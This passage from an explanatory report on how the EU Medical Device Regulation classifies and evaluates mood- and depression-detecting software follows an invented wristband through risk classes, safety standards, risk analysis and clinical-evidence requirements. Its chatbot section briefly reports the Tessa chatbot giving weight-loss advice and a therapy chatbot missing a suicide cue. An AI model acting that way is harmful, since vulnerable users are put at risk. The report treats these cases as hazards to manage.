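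The revised guidance narrows the prevention argument. A summary by the consultancy NSF, *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025), lists new advice on disease-prevention software among the main changes. That advice puts the MDCG's example of arterial-stiffness software in class IIa. A training app that measures nothing might still stay in class I, but an app that reads the user's pulse to prevent heart disease probably would not, nor would a stress wristband marketed for the same purpose.

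OpenRegulatory called the class I situation a mess from 2020 to 2022 and still thought so after the revision, although other consultants had welcomed the new example as a clarification. The speech app fits the Johner Institute's argument well, since nobody makes a medical decision from the words it speaks, and a fertility light is used for a decision that is neither diagnostic nor therapeutic. The MDCG's own examples therefore support a narrower reading of the first part of Rule 11 than its general statement does. But two examples are weak support for a company that wants to sell a depression app in class I.

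The MDCG's view is not binding, so a maker may argue that its fixed exercise programme treats depression without informing any decision. This is risky because no notified body checks a class I app before sale, and an error may come to light only when an authority objects, after thousands of people have bought the product. A competitor may also challenge the classification before an authority does. In Diagramm Halbach, the case about hospital wristbands, a German association sued under unfair-competition law, and a company that has paid for a class IIa certificate has an obvious motive to use the same law against a rival that has not.

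### The Commission's proposed rule

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, would reform the MDR and includes a new Rule 11. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that, according to a Commission official, the aim was to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in needlessly high classes.

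The new rule covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, monitoring or alleviation of a disease or condition, along with a few related purposes. Such software is in class I unless one of three exceptions applies:

- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible harm.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious harm or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
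- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious one, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

The proposal removes the separate part on monitoring and moves the IMDRF's vocabulary from guidance into the law. It leaves Rule 22 and implementing rules 3.3 and 3.5 unchanged.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about the new text. The consultancy deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be Reclassified as MDR Class 1* predicts that the vast majority of stand-alone medical software will be in class I and certified by its makers. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) also expects class I to become available to more software, including software now in class IIa, but warns that "serious" and "critical" leave too much room for interpretation. Arthur Cox's *Medtech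 Regulatory and Compliance* more cautiously expects some software to move to a lower class. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the new text largely confirms what the industry had already concluded, that almost all medical device software is in class IIa or higher.

Those who think software could still be class I under the proposed rule rely on its opening, which makes class I the starting point, while sceptics rely on the last exception. A medical situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and each now has its own exception. COCIR points out that the last one appears to catch everything non-serious, and that the strictest applicable part of the rule prevails in any case. It concludes that class I "appears not possible".

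This strict reading makes the separate mention of software that drives or informs clinical management in a serious situation redundant, because every output for a serious situation would already be in class IIb. The wording makes more sense if the first words of each exception cover only software that itself treats or diagnoses. The three exceptions then match the MDCG's existing table, except that the two cells for software that drives or informs clinical management in a non-serious situation move from class IIa to class I. The Commission probably meant this more lenient reading, though its drafters did not write it down.

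Even so, only two of the nine cells change. The prediction that most software will fall to class I would be correct only if most medical software were for minor conditions and did not diagnose or treat them.

The table below applies both readings to the wristband. For contrast, its last row adds an invented app that analyses a diary of mild tension headaches and lists possible triggers for the user to discuss at their next doctor's visit.

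| Product | Today | Proposed rule, strict reading | Proposed rule, generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B, as a diagnosis of depression | IIb | IIb | IIb |
| Claim B, as an early sign for a doctor to check | IIa, if the authorities accept the description | IIb | IIa |
| Claim C, the app adapts the therapy itself | III | III | III |
| Claim C, a specialist chooses the therapy | IIa | IIb | IIa |
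| Headache diary | IIa | IIa | I |

Neither claim falls into class I on either reading. Claim C stays in class III because the reform keeps Rule 22. On the strict reading, the reform would raise the class of some products, including therapy software that leaves the choice to a specialist. The MDCG's speech app might also move to a higher class, since the proposed rule covers software that compensates for a condition and has no closing sentence on "all other software".

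The scope of the strict reading depends on the meaning of "risk of causing". COCIR complains that the text does not specify whether the risk must come from the output, the disease, the situation or the way people use the software. If it must come from the output, a specialist's review lowers it and the therapy software could stay in class IIa, but review cannot keep it there if the disease alone is enough.

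### COCIR's alternative and the next drafts

COCIR would drop the phrase "confers a clinical benefit" and the distinction between driving and informing. It would instead classify software by how serious the situation is and whether a health professional oversees the output. Without oversight, software would be in class III for critical situations and class IIb for serious ones. With oversight, it would be in class IIa for both. All software for non-serious situations would be in class I. COCIR argues that authorities can check for oversight by asking concrete questions, such as whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can overrule it.

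COCIR's warning that a maker could get into class I simply by writing "informs" instead of "drives" in its intended purpose is weaker on the generous reading of the Commission's text. On that reading, the two words lead to the same class in serious situations and in non-serious ones. They lead to different classes only in critical situations, where the choice is between IIa and IIb. Entry to class I depends on whether a situation is "serious" or "non-serious", as Baker McKenzie suspected. The MDCG calls depression serious without distinguishing mild cases from severe ones. A maker would have a new reason to present claim B as help with "mild low mood", and authorities would have to decide whether mild depression is a non-serious condition.

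COCIR's test would suit its own members, whose scanners and radiotherapy systems are usually operated by professionals. Stroke-imaging software could fall from class III to class IIa as long as a radiologist reviews the images. The wristband, sold directly to consumers under claim B, would stay in class IIb because no professional would oversee its use. That result is defensible, since the buyer of a 60-euro gadget is the person least able to spot a wrong answer.

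The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. The Council's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records broad support for better coordination between national authorities on classification, and several delegations wanted a more streamlined procedure. The report does not single out the wording of Rule 11 for further work. The member states' health ministers have since agreed a common position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*). Parliament's public health committee has adopted a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

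The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, responded to the committee's vote by warning that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It repeated the concern about the ministers' position in its *Medizinprodukte*. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the PIP scandal is still a reason to take the warning seriously. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council settle on a final text.

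## Safety and performance requirements for software

Once the wristband's maker chooses claim B, "detects signs of depression", it has to show that the product is safe and that it works. Annex I of the MDR sets out 23 general safety and performance requirements for this. They apply to every medical device, whatever its class, as far as they are relevant to its purpose. None would apply to the wristband under claim A, but under claim B the maker has to meet all of them except those on sterility, radiation and animal tissue.

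Point 1 of Annex I requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intends and its risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Software that is meant to detect depression but cannot do so therefore fails Annex I even if it harms nobody, because it has no benefit to justify even a small risk.

### Reducing risk in a fixed order

Under point 3, the maker must run a risk management system for the whole life of the device. The maker identifies the foreseeable hazards, estimates and controls the risk from each, and revises the analysis as reports come in from users. As well as correct use, the estimate has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as wearing the band too loosely, lending it to a partner or checking the app instead of seeing a doctor.

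Point 4 sets the order in which the maker must look for remedies:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Add protective measures, such as alarms, against risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Give users warnings and, where appropriate, training.

Makers cannot start with the cheapest remedy, a sentence in instructions that few buyers read. They must judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the device as a whole, and tell users about it.

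Point 2 limits the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" to reductions that do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a maker does not have to prevent every false alarm by never raising an alarm, because the product would then be useless. Point 2 does not mention cost, so on its wording a maker cannot refuse a worthwhile safeguard just because it is too expensive for a 60-euro product.

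### What the points require of an app and a wristband

Point 5 requires the maker to limit use error by reducing risks from the device's ergonomics and the place where people use it, and by considering the users' knowledge, training and health. Depression often impairs concentration, so a result that takes three screens to explain is poorly suited to the wristband's wearers.

Devices with a diagnostic or measuring function must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and the maker must state the limits of that accuracy (point 15). Measurements must be in legal units. A depression score from 0 to 100 has no legal unit, unlike pulse or skin conductance, but the maker must still state how accurate it is because detecting depression is a diagnostic function.

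Point 17, the main one for software, requires repeatable, reliable performance and development in line with the state of the art, including information security and testing. For phone apps, the maker must take account of the screen's size and contrast and of changing light and noise. It must also specify the minimum hardware, network and security requirements. Point 14 also covers the risk of software interacting badly with its IT environment, such as when a phone update stops the app from reading the band overnight.

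Point 17 requires the maker to eliminate or reduce the risks that arise in a "single fault condition", which is hard to apply to software. Granlund and colleagues observe that the old directive used this term for electrical and other physical hazards, and that it has no generally accepted meaning for software. They suggest starting from the electrical standard IEC 60601-1, which defines it as a condition in which one safeguard has failed or one abnormal condition is present. For the wristband, that could mean a sensor that loses contact with the skin or a server that does not respond. A sensible app would then display "no result" instead of yesterday's score.

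Point 18 requires a device that monitors a patient's clinical parameters to have an alarm for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. The wording leaves it unclear whether a depression detector needs one. Its maker could argue that pulse and skin conductance cannot reveal a suicidal crisis, so nothing would trigger an alarm. An assessor could reply that a product for depressed people needs some way to respond to such a crisis.

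Devices for lay people must meet extra requirements under point 22. The manufacturer must reduce errors in handling the device and interpreting its results. Where appropriate, users must be able to check that the device will work, and the device must warn them if it has failed to produce a valid result.

Point 23 covers the label and the instructions. The label must identify the product as a medical device. The instructions must include the intended purpose, the remaining risks, the claimed accuracy of any measuring function, and the circumstances in which a lay user should consult a health professional. They must also tell users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority. A maker may leave out the instructions only if the device is in class I or IIa and people can use it safely without them. Claim B would probably put a device in class IIb, in which case the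 maker must supply them.

### Standards that supply the method

Annex I sets goals but gives little detail on how to reach them, so manufacturers take their methods from international standards. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous situation (in which someone is exposed to the hazard) and from the harm itself. The standard sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer decides in advance what level it will accept.

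IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and requirements through coding and testing to maintenance. Developers assign their software to one of three safety classes, which are separate from the wristband's three claims and the MDR's risk classes. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide*, a failure of class A software causes no injury or only an acceptable risk, a class B failure could cause a non-serious injury, and a class C failure could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more work. Developers need not document the architecture of class A software, but they must produce a detailed design for each unit of class C software. Unless safeguards outside the software reduce the risk, the wristband's detection software probably belongs in class C, because a missed case of depression can end in suicide.

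The standard also covers components the maker did not write. The maker must specify what it needs from each one, check the published lists of the component's known faults and analyse how every change affects safety. Granlund and colleagues point out that this is awkward for software built on a public cloud platform, where the maker's own code may be the smaller part and the supplier can change the rest.

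The second edition of IEC 62304, which was still a draft in October 2026 according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), would replace the three classes with two levels. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II covers classes B and C. The new edition would also extend from medical device software to health software in general, which may include wellness apps, according to Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. That would give the maker of a claim A wristband a standard to follow, but would not bring the product under the MDR.

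IEC 62366-1 covers usability. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, works out which mistakes could hurt someone, and tests the product with representative users. IEC 81001-5-1 covers security, including threat modelling, testing defences and handling vulnerabilities found after release.

Standards are voluntary, but if the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a device that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) lists these standards, and the Commission has extended it several times. The latest extension, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026), added the general standard for medical electrical equipment.

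| Standard | Subject | Presumption of conformity under the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO 14971 | Risk management | Yes |
| EN ISO 13485 | Quality management | Yes |
| EN ISO 15223-1 | Symbols on labels | Yes |
| EN 60601-1 | Safety of medical electrical equipment | Yes, since June 2026 |
| IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | No |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | No |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security in the product life cycle | No |

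The three standards most important to an app therefore have no legal force. According to MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), the list had 65 references in July 2026. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for 277, according to Chen's *EU MDR Harmonised Standards* (2026). A further draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182 as regards harmonised standards* (2026), would add references for condoms, washer-disinfectors and lasers, but again none for software.

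Makers still follow the unlisted standards because point 17 requires the state of the art, and following these standards is the obvious way to show it. Chen notes that notified bodies may expect the latest version of a standard even if it is not on the list. A maker using an unlisted standard such as IEC 62304 has to show that following it satisfies Annex I, whereas for ISO 14971, which is listed, it only has to show that it followed the standard. This gives the notified body more room to disagree about IEC 62304.

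### A risk analysis for claim B

Suppose 1,000 people wear the band and 50 of them have depression. At its first setting, the software misses 10 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. At a more sensitive setting, it misses only 5 but wrongly flags 190. These figures are invented, and the maker would have to establish the real ones in its clinical evidence. Because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, the maker has to weigh five fewer missed cases against 95 more false alarms, and then look for controls that do not depend on the threshold.

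A wrong negative result is a hazard because it can falsely reassure the user. For example, a woman with suicidal thoughts might see a green circle and "no signs of depression" in the app and decide not to call anyone. She could die, so the harm has the highest severity. The maker cannot reliably estimate the probability of this harm, because it cannot know how many wearers would have sought help without the app. ISO 14971 allows the maker to evaluate such a risk from the severity of the possible consequences.

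The first remedy is to design the app without the green circle or any other all-clear, because a negative result means only that the app found nothing in two signals. The app can also withhold results when the data are poor. As a protective measure, it can ask how the wearer feels and show a crisis line on every screen. If she reports thoughts of suicide, her answer overrides the sensors. The last remedy is the instructions, which explain that the band cannot rule out depression and is not for emergencies. A wearer may still ignore the question and take the absence of a warning as good news. The maker has to weigh that remaining risk against the benefit to people whose depression the band catches early, and may have to conclude that the benefit is too small.

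A false alarm does milder harm but affects many more people. A healthy man whose wrist device alerts him that he may be depressed might worry for a week and pay for an appointment, and a few people might end up taking medicine they do not need. The manufacturer can design the software to wait for a pattern that lasts two weeks, so that one bad night does not trigger an alert. The software can then ask the wearer to complete a short, established depression questionnaire before it sends an alert. Usability testing under IEC 62366-1 should show whether wearers read "signs of depression" as a suggestion or as a diagnosis.

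ISO 14971 requires the maker to check whether a control creates new risks. The two-week wait makes the first hazard worse, because somebody who deteriorates quickly gets no alert in time. The question about suicidal thoughts therefore has to work from the first day, independently of the wait. Some unnecessary appointments will remain, and the maker must disclose them and keep counting them after the launch.

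A device can do harm without any error if its feedback causes stress. MoodWings, a winged device meant to calm drivers, made them more stressed in a simulator, although they drove more safely with it. Both their own accounts and physiological measures showed the stress. The wristband could likewise distress someone who may already be ill, and a rising score might raise the wearer's pulse, which would push the score up further.

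Delayed feedback may be safer than live feedback. *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (2024) describes a 100-day study of 122 people whose smartwatches prompted them when their bodies showed signs of stress. They recorded whether they felt stressed and why, and received weekly charts of their patterns. Over 14 weeks they reported less intense and less frequent stress, along with fourteen kinds of behaviour change. The study does not prove that the app reduced their stress, and the participants were not patients with depression. Leijser (2025) notes in *Exploring the Effect of Wearable Stress Feedback on Stress and Relaxation* that earlier research found such feedback effective when people combined it with stress management.

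The maker could therefore replace the live score with weekly summaries, suggest an action with each one, and let wearers turn the feedback off. Some people will still check the app compulsively. The maker can look for this in its usage data and should treat it as a safety signal, even though frequent use is a commercial success for most consumer apps.

### Harm from chatbots

An app that holds conversations can do harm in more ways, because its maker cannot review every sentence beforehand. Woodward and colleagues warned in 2019 that chatbots which generate their own replies could make hurtful comments about mental health. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it advised users on cutting calories and losing weight. Researchers had designed Tessa with fixed replies, and the company that ran it later added generative AI. In 2025 a Stanford-led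 team tested chatbots offered for therapy. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, one chatbot answered the question and failed to recognise a possible suicide risk.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, or whether the same people would have been better off without a chatbot. Newer models may also handle the Stanford prompts better. For a manufacturer under the MDR, one documented case is still enough to make the hazard foreseeable, so the hazard belongs in the risk file.

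IEC 62304 is meant to catch changes like the one in the Tessa case. Adding a generative component would have required a new analysis of what could go wrong before release. Under the order in point 4, the maker of a therapy chatbot would first limit what the software can discuss and use reviewed replies for any mention of self-harm. It would then add a handover to a human, and finally a warning under the chat window that the software makes mistakes.

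### Cybersecurity

Point 17 makes information security part of software development, and point 18 requires protection against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working as intended. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019, revised July 2020) explains how to meet these duties. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) summarises the guidance as treating security as part of safety throughout a device's life. The maker designs and tests controls, describes the secure environment the device needs, watches for vulnerabilities after release, and tells users how to stay protected.

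Mondaq's *EU MDGC issues new guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices* explains that loss of access is also a risk. If the wristband's server goes down, a wearer who relies on its alerts may not notice that they have stopped. An attacker who altered the data could cause false reassurance or a false alarm, the two errors considered in the risk analysis.

The current text covers data theft less clearly. Copying a list of wearers with signs of depression does not stop any wristband from working, so point 18 may not apply, even though an employer or insurer could use the list to seriously harm those wearers. Data protection law covers the theft either way.

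The Commission's December 2025 proposal would close much of this gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), it would add to Annex I a duty to minimise risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, including risks from software updates and network connections. A new Article 87a would also require manufacturers to report device vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a device's security, within 30 days of learning of them. The reports would go through Eudamed, the EU database on medical devices, to national cybersecurity response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

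The proposed 30-day deadline is longer than the one for ordinary connected products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes devices covered by the MDR and requires makers of other connected products to give a first warning of an exploited flaw within 24 hours, starting in September 2026. If Parliament and the Council accept the 30 days, the maker of a stress tracker will have to report an exploited flaw much sooner than the maker of the same wristband sold to detect depression.

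## Clinical evidence for software that infers mental states

The wristband's risk analysis used invented error rates. The maker must replace them with measured ones before selling the product under claim B, "detects signs of depression", and Article 61 of the MDR governs the clinical evidence required. Measuring these rates is harder than testing a thermometer because no blood test or scan shows whether someone is depressed, so the maker must first decide what to compare the software's results with.

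### From a signal to a mental state

Software that infers mental states estimates stress, mood, emotion or a mental disorder from signals such as pulse, voice, brain activity, phone use or typed text. It typically records a signal, divides the recording into short windows and computes a set of numbers, called features, from each window. A statistical model then turns the features into a score or a category such as "stressed".

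The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger, controls the sweat glands, and sweat increases the skin's electrical conductance. The skin conductance signal has a slowly changing baseline, which varies with the surroundings and from person to person, and brief rises that take one to three seconds to develop. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, describe how developers separate the two and compute features such as the number and height of the rises. In their own experiments, they computed 116 features from 30-second windows.

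The software computes heart rate and the variation between beats from a person's pulse. It also measures pitch, pauses and speed in their voice, because people with major depression tend to speak more slowly, pause for longer and vary their pitch less. Phones supply data on movement and habits. Woodward and colleagues describe a study that followed 83 students through their phones and wrist sensors. Those who reported depression slept less regularly, moved less and visited fewer places. The software detected depression with a precision of 69.1%, so about three in ten of its alerts were wrong.

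The developer trains the model on windows of data that are already labelled, for example as "stressed" or "calm". A training algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as often as possible, and the developer then tests it on windows not used in training. Because the model learns to reproduce the labels, it cannot be a better guide to someone's mental state than the labels are.

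### Where the labels come from

For stress, the label often comes from a laboratory procedure in which a participant sits quietly for a while and then gives a speech or does mental arithmetic in front of observers. The researcher labels the quiet period "not stressed" and the task "stressed". The label records the assigned condition, so someone who enjoys public speaking gets the same label as someone who dreads it. Talking and standing also change the pulse, so the model may partly learn to recognise those activities.

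Other researchers ask participants how they feel, which is closer to what a stress tracker is supposed to report, but they often ask only a few times. The review *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* (2025) lists a study of 32 teachers with accuracies of up to 94% from heart rate and 100% from skin conductance, and a study of 30 students doing Sudoku puzzles with accuracies of 95% to 99%. In both studies, each participant rated their stress only three times, once per session. Every window of sensor data from a session therefore had the same label, and a model could score well by recognising the session.

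For depression, the label usually comes from a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have troubled a person over the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more out of 27 counts as a positive result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% compared with a diagnostic interview. Software trained on PHQ-9 results is therefore trained to reproduce a test that misclassifies about one person in seven.

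Wiley and colleagues also showed how much the choice of questionnaire can affect measured accuracy. They took an open-source model that its developers had trained on the voices of about 35,000 people and applied it, unchanged, to recordings of pregnant women in the United States who had filled in two depression questionnaires in the same session. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with depression a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.510 with the first questionnaire as the label and 0.645 with the second.

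Both results came from the same women, recordings and model, and only the questionnaire used to label the women had changed. A likely reason for the gap is that the first questionnaire, a version of the PHQ-9, includes physical symptoms such as tiredness, which pregnancy can cause. The voice scores followed answers about crying and sadness more closely. The researchers had not planned this comparison and had altered the second questionnaire, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a maker that reports an accuracy figure without naming the questionnaire behind it has left out essential information.

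### What Article 61 and the MDCG ask for

Article 61 requires the manufacturer to "specify and justify" the level of clinical evidence, which must suit the device's characteristics and intended purpose. The article sets no minimum number of patients. The evidence must be sufficient in amount and quality for a qualified person to judge whether the device is safe and achieves its intended benefit.

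MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence for software into three parts:

- Valid clinical association: the software's output is linked to the condition or physiological state named in the intended purpose. The link must be accepted by the medical community or described in peer-reviewed literature.
- Technical performance: the software generates its intended output from the input data accurately, reliably and precisely.
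- Clinical performance: the output is clinically relevant when the intended users apply the software to the intended population under the intended conditions.

The guidance illustrates the first part with software that detects an irregular heartbeat from digital stethoscope recordings. Its maker has to show that abnormal heart sounds are associated with an irregular heartbeat. The maker would also have to show that the software identifies those sounds correctly, and that in practice it finds the patients who have an irregular heartbeat. The three parts need not be done in order, and a single study can contribute to more than one.

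The MDCG accepts that the benefit of software may lie in giving accurate medical information, because a patient's recovery also depends on later tests and treatment. The wristband's maker therefore does not have to prove under claim B that wearers recover from depression. But the maker must weigh the benefits and risks against current medical practice, which includes a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

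### When existing data will do

A clinical investigation is any systematic study of a device in people to assess its safety or performance. The MDR requires one for class III devices, with some exceptions, including certain modifications of the maker's own device. The wristband would probably need one under claim C. Claim B puts it in a lower class, so the maker can in principle rely on existing data if it can justify doing so.

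The MDCG bases the choice between a prospective and a retrospective study largely on what the software's output is for. If the output predicts a patient's future state, or affects clinical outcomes or care decisions, the maker may need a prospective study, in which researchers recruit participants and then collect the data. Otherwise, a retrospective analysis of existing data may be enough. The data must come from the target population and be sufficient in amount and quality.

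One of the MDCG's examples is a sleep app that uses movement and sound to rate sleep quality, monitor people with sleep disorders such as sleep apnoea, and estimate whether breathing therapy will work for them. Published research firmly links sleep quality to concentration, mood and heart disease, but does not firmly show that sleep quality predicts whether the therapy will succeed. The maker can use published research to support the first link but has to produce new data for the second, in this example by analysing old patient records.

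A maker can also use clinical data on an equivalent device. According to DocMCP's *MDCG 2020-5*, an unofficial summary of the MDCG's guidance on equivalence, the two devices' technical, biological and clinical characteristics must all match. For a wristband, biological equivalence is easy to show because it concerns materials touching the skin. Technical equivalence is much harder, because the MDR counts software algorithms among the technical characteristics and a competitor is unlikely to reveal how it trained its model. Equivalence is therefore more useful to a company updating its own product than to a newcomer. The Johner Institute's *clinical evaluation of software* describes the usual route, through data on the device or a proven equivalent, as often making little sense for software, and presents the MDCG's three-part method as a possible alternative.

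Article 61(10) allows a maker to rely on non-clinical testing alone if clinical data would not be appropriate. The maker must justify this choice using its risk analysis and still write a clinical evaluation. The exemption could suit software that only measures something well understood. It would hardly suit claim B, because no bench test can show whether a wearer is depressed.

### Laboratory accuracy

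Two of the stress-detection studies that Woodward and colleagues surveyed in 2019 reported accuracies above 90%. One classified students' stress during exams from their brain activity, and the other detected drivers' stress with 97.4% accuracy from heartbeat variation and skin conductance over five minutes. But most studies of well-being technology had fewer than 15 participants, and very few used data from everyday life. In one study that did, six people with dementia and 30 staff in a nursing home wore a sensor for two months. The sensor's accuracy ranged from 9.9% to 89.4%, depending on the level of stress and the threshold.

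The newer literature has more data but is hard to interpret. Liu and Ning reviewed 22 studies that detected stress from skin conductance alone. On WESAD, a popular public dataset from 15 people, reported accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 98.6%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers ran the tests. Some studies put windows from the same person in both the training and test data, so the model could recognise the individual. One research group reported a score of 0.92 out of 1 this way. When it later tested another model on the same dataset with each person held out in turn, the score was 0.85. In several other studies, including one that reported 100% accuracy, information from the test data leaked into the training.

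Liu and Ning also ran their own tests on five datasets with 95 people in total, always testing on people whose data had not been used to train the model. They used a measure on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. One of their best models scored 0.74 on WESAD when trained on other WESAD participants, but 0.20 when trained on the other four datasets. A model trained on data from a memory task and then applied to WESAD labelled 95% of the stressed windows as stress, but also 97% of the calm ones.

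The drop in performance outside the laboratory matters under the MDR because clinical performance concerns the intended users and conditions of use. Wristband users will climb stairs, drink coffee and argue with their families, and none of the laboratory protocols covers all of these activities. A maker that cites a laboratory figure in its clinical evaluation therefore has evidence only of performance under laboratory conditions.

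### Stress in daily life

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) tested stress tracking in ordinary life. The researchers, from Leiden University in the Netherlands, asked students to wear a Garmin smartwatch for 85 days and answer short surveys on their phones four times a day. Students rated their agreement with "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch calculated its own stress score from 0 to 100, based on heart rate, heartbeat variation and activity. The stress analysis covered 730 students.

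The watch's score was almost unrelated to the stress students reported. When a student reported one point more stress than usual, the score was on average only half a point higher. The standardised association was 0.026, where 0 means no relationship. For a substantial number of students, the score tended to fall as reported stress rose. The researchers repeated the analysis with 15 time windows, lasting from 15 minutes to four hours and placed before, around or after each survey, and the result hardly changed. The same watches did better on sleep. The standardised association between sleep duration and students' ratings of their own sleep was 0.26, ten times as strong.

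Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. Excitement and fear both raise the heart rate, so the watch may register any arousal as stress. The body can also be under strain without the person feeling it. In an earlier study, the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. Garmin's algorithm is hard to check because it is a trade secret. More than half of the scores were in the watch's "no stress" range, with a cluster at the upper limit of 25. The researchers speculate that the company may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

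Other studies of the Garmin score had similar results. The review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (2026) lists one in which the score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity but not with tense or agitated ones. In another, the score did little to improve predictions of reported stress, which was most strongly linked to heart rate.

The invented wristband might still work, because it also measures skin conductance, which Garmin's score does not use. The Leiden team asked about stress with a single question, and many students reported little stress, which makes any link harder to find. The study also excluded students with moderate or severe depression at the start. But it followed far more participants for far more days than the laboratory studies did, and its finding should worry anyone who wants to base a medical claim on a consumer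 stress score. Doubts about the science are also one reason the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

### Depression from wearables and voice

In theory, depression looks easier to detect than momentary stress, since it lasts for weeks and affects sleep and movement, which wearables measure fairly well. The meta-analysis *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93%. It found only two studies on detecting depressive episodes, which is a different task from telling patients apart from healthy people. Their pooled sensitivity was 86%, but their specificity was 65%.

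Pooled accuracy figures depend on whom the researchers recruited. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji et al., 2026) combined two weeks of Garmin data from 282 people, some of them Dutch students and the others outpatients with diagnosed depression at a German university clinic. Using the watch data alone, the model identified people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 with an AUC of 0.82, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 73%.

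The researchers then tested a model that used no watch data, only whether the person belonged to the student group or the patient group. Its AUC was 0.78. Much of the watch model's apparent ability to detect depression could therefore have come from telling students from patients, who differed in age, country and daily routine as well as in mood. When the researchers adjusted for age, the watch model's AUC fell to 0.71. They could not train the model on one group and test it on the other because too few students were depressed. Few participants had the mild symptoms that an early-warning product is meant to detect.

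Results for speech follow a similar pattern. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team, which reached an AUC of 0.93 with 44 patients and 52 healthy people at one German hospital. Woodward and colleagues describe a study of people with bipolar disorder in which accuracy for depression was 67% on structured speech and 49% on ordinary phone calls.

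Wiley and colleagues ran the stricter test of applying a model to a different population. They trained it on voice recordings of pregnant women and tested it on two sets of clinical interviews with 189 and 219 other adults. The AUCs were 0.505 and 0.478, no better than guessing. Because the model had not worked among pregnant women either, this is weak evidence about whether such models transfer between populations. The open-source model trained on 35,000 people provides a better test. It reached an AUC of about 0.71 on the clinical interviews and, for the pregnant women, 0.51 or 0.65 depending on the questionnaire. A larger training set evidently helps, but an AUC of 0.71 is still far below what a screening product needs.

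### The three parts applied to claim B

To show a valid clinical association, the wristband's maker needs literature that links pulse and skin conductance to depression. The many studies linking skin conductance to stress are not enough, because stress is not depression. There is some evidence for pulse. In Hehlmann and colleagues' data, the group with more severe depression had an average resting heart rate of 69 beats a minute, against 64 in the other group. But poor fitness, medication and age also change resting heart rate.

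Technical performance is the easiest part to show. The maker can compare the band's sensors with laboratory instruments, test them on moving arms and with a loose strap, and check that the same input always produces the same score. It can use public datasets for some of this work.

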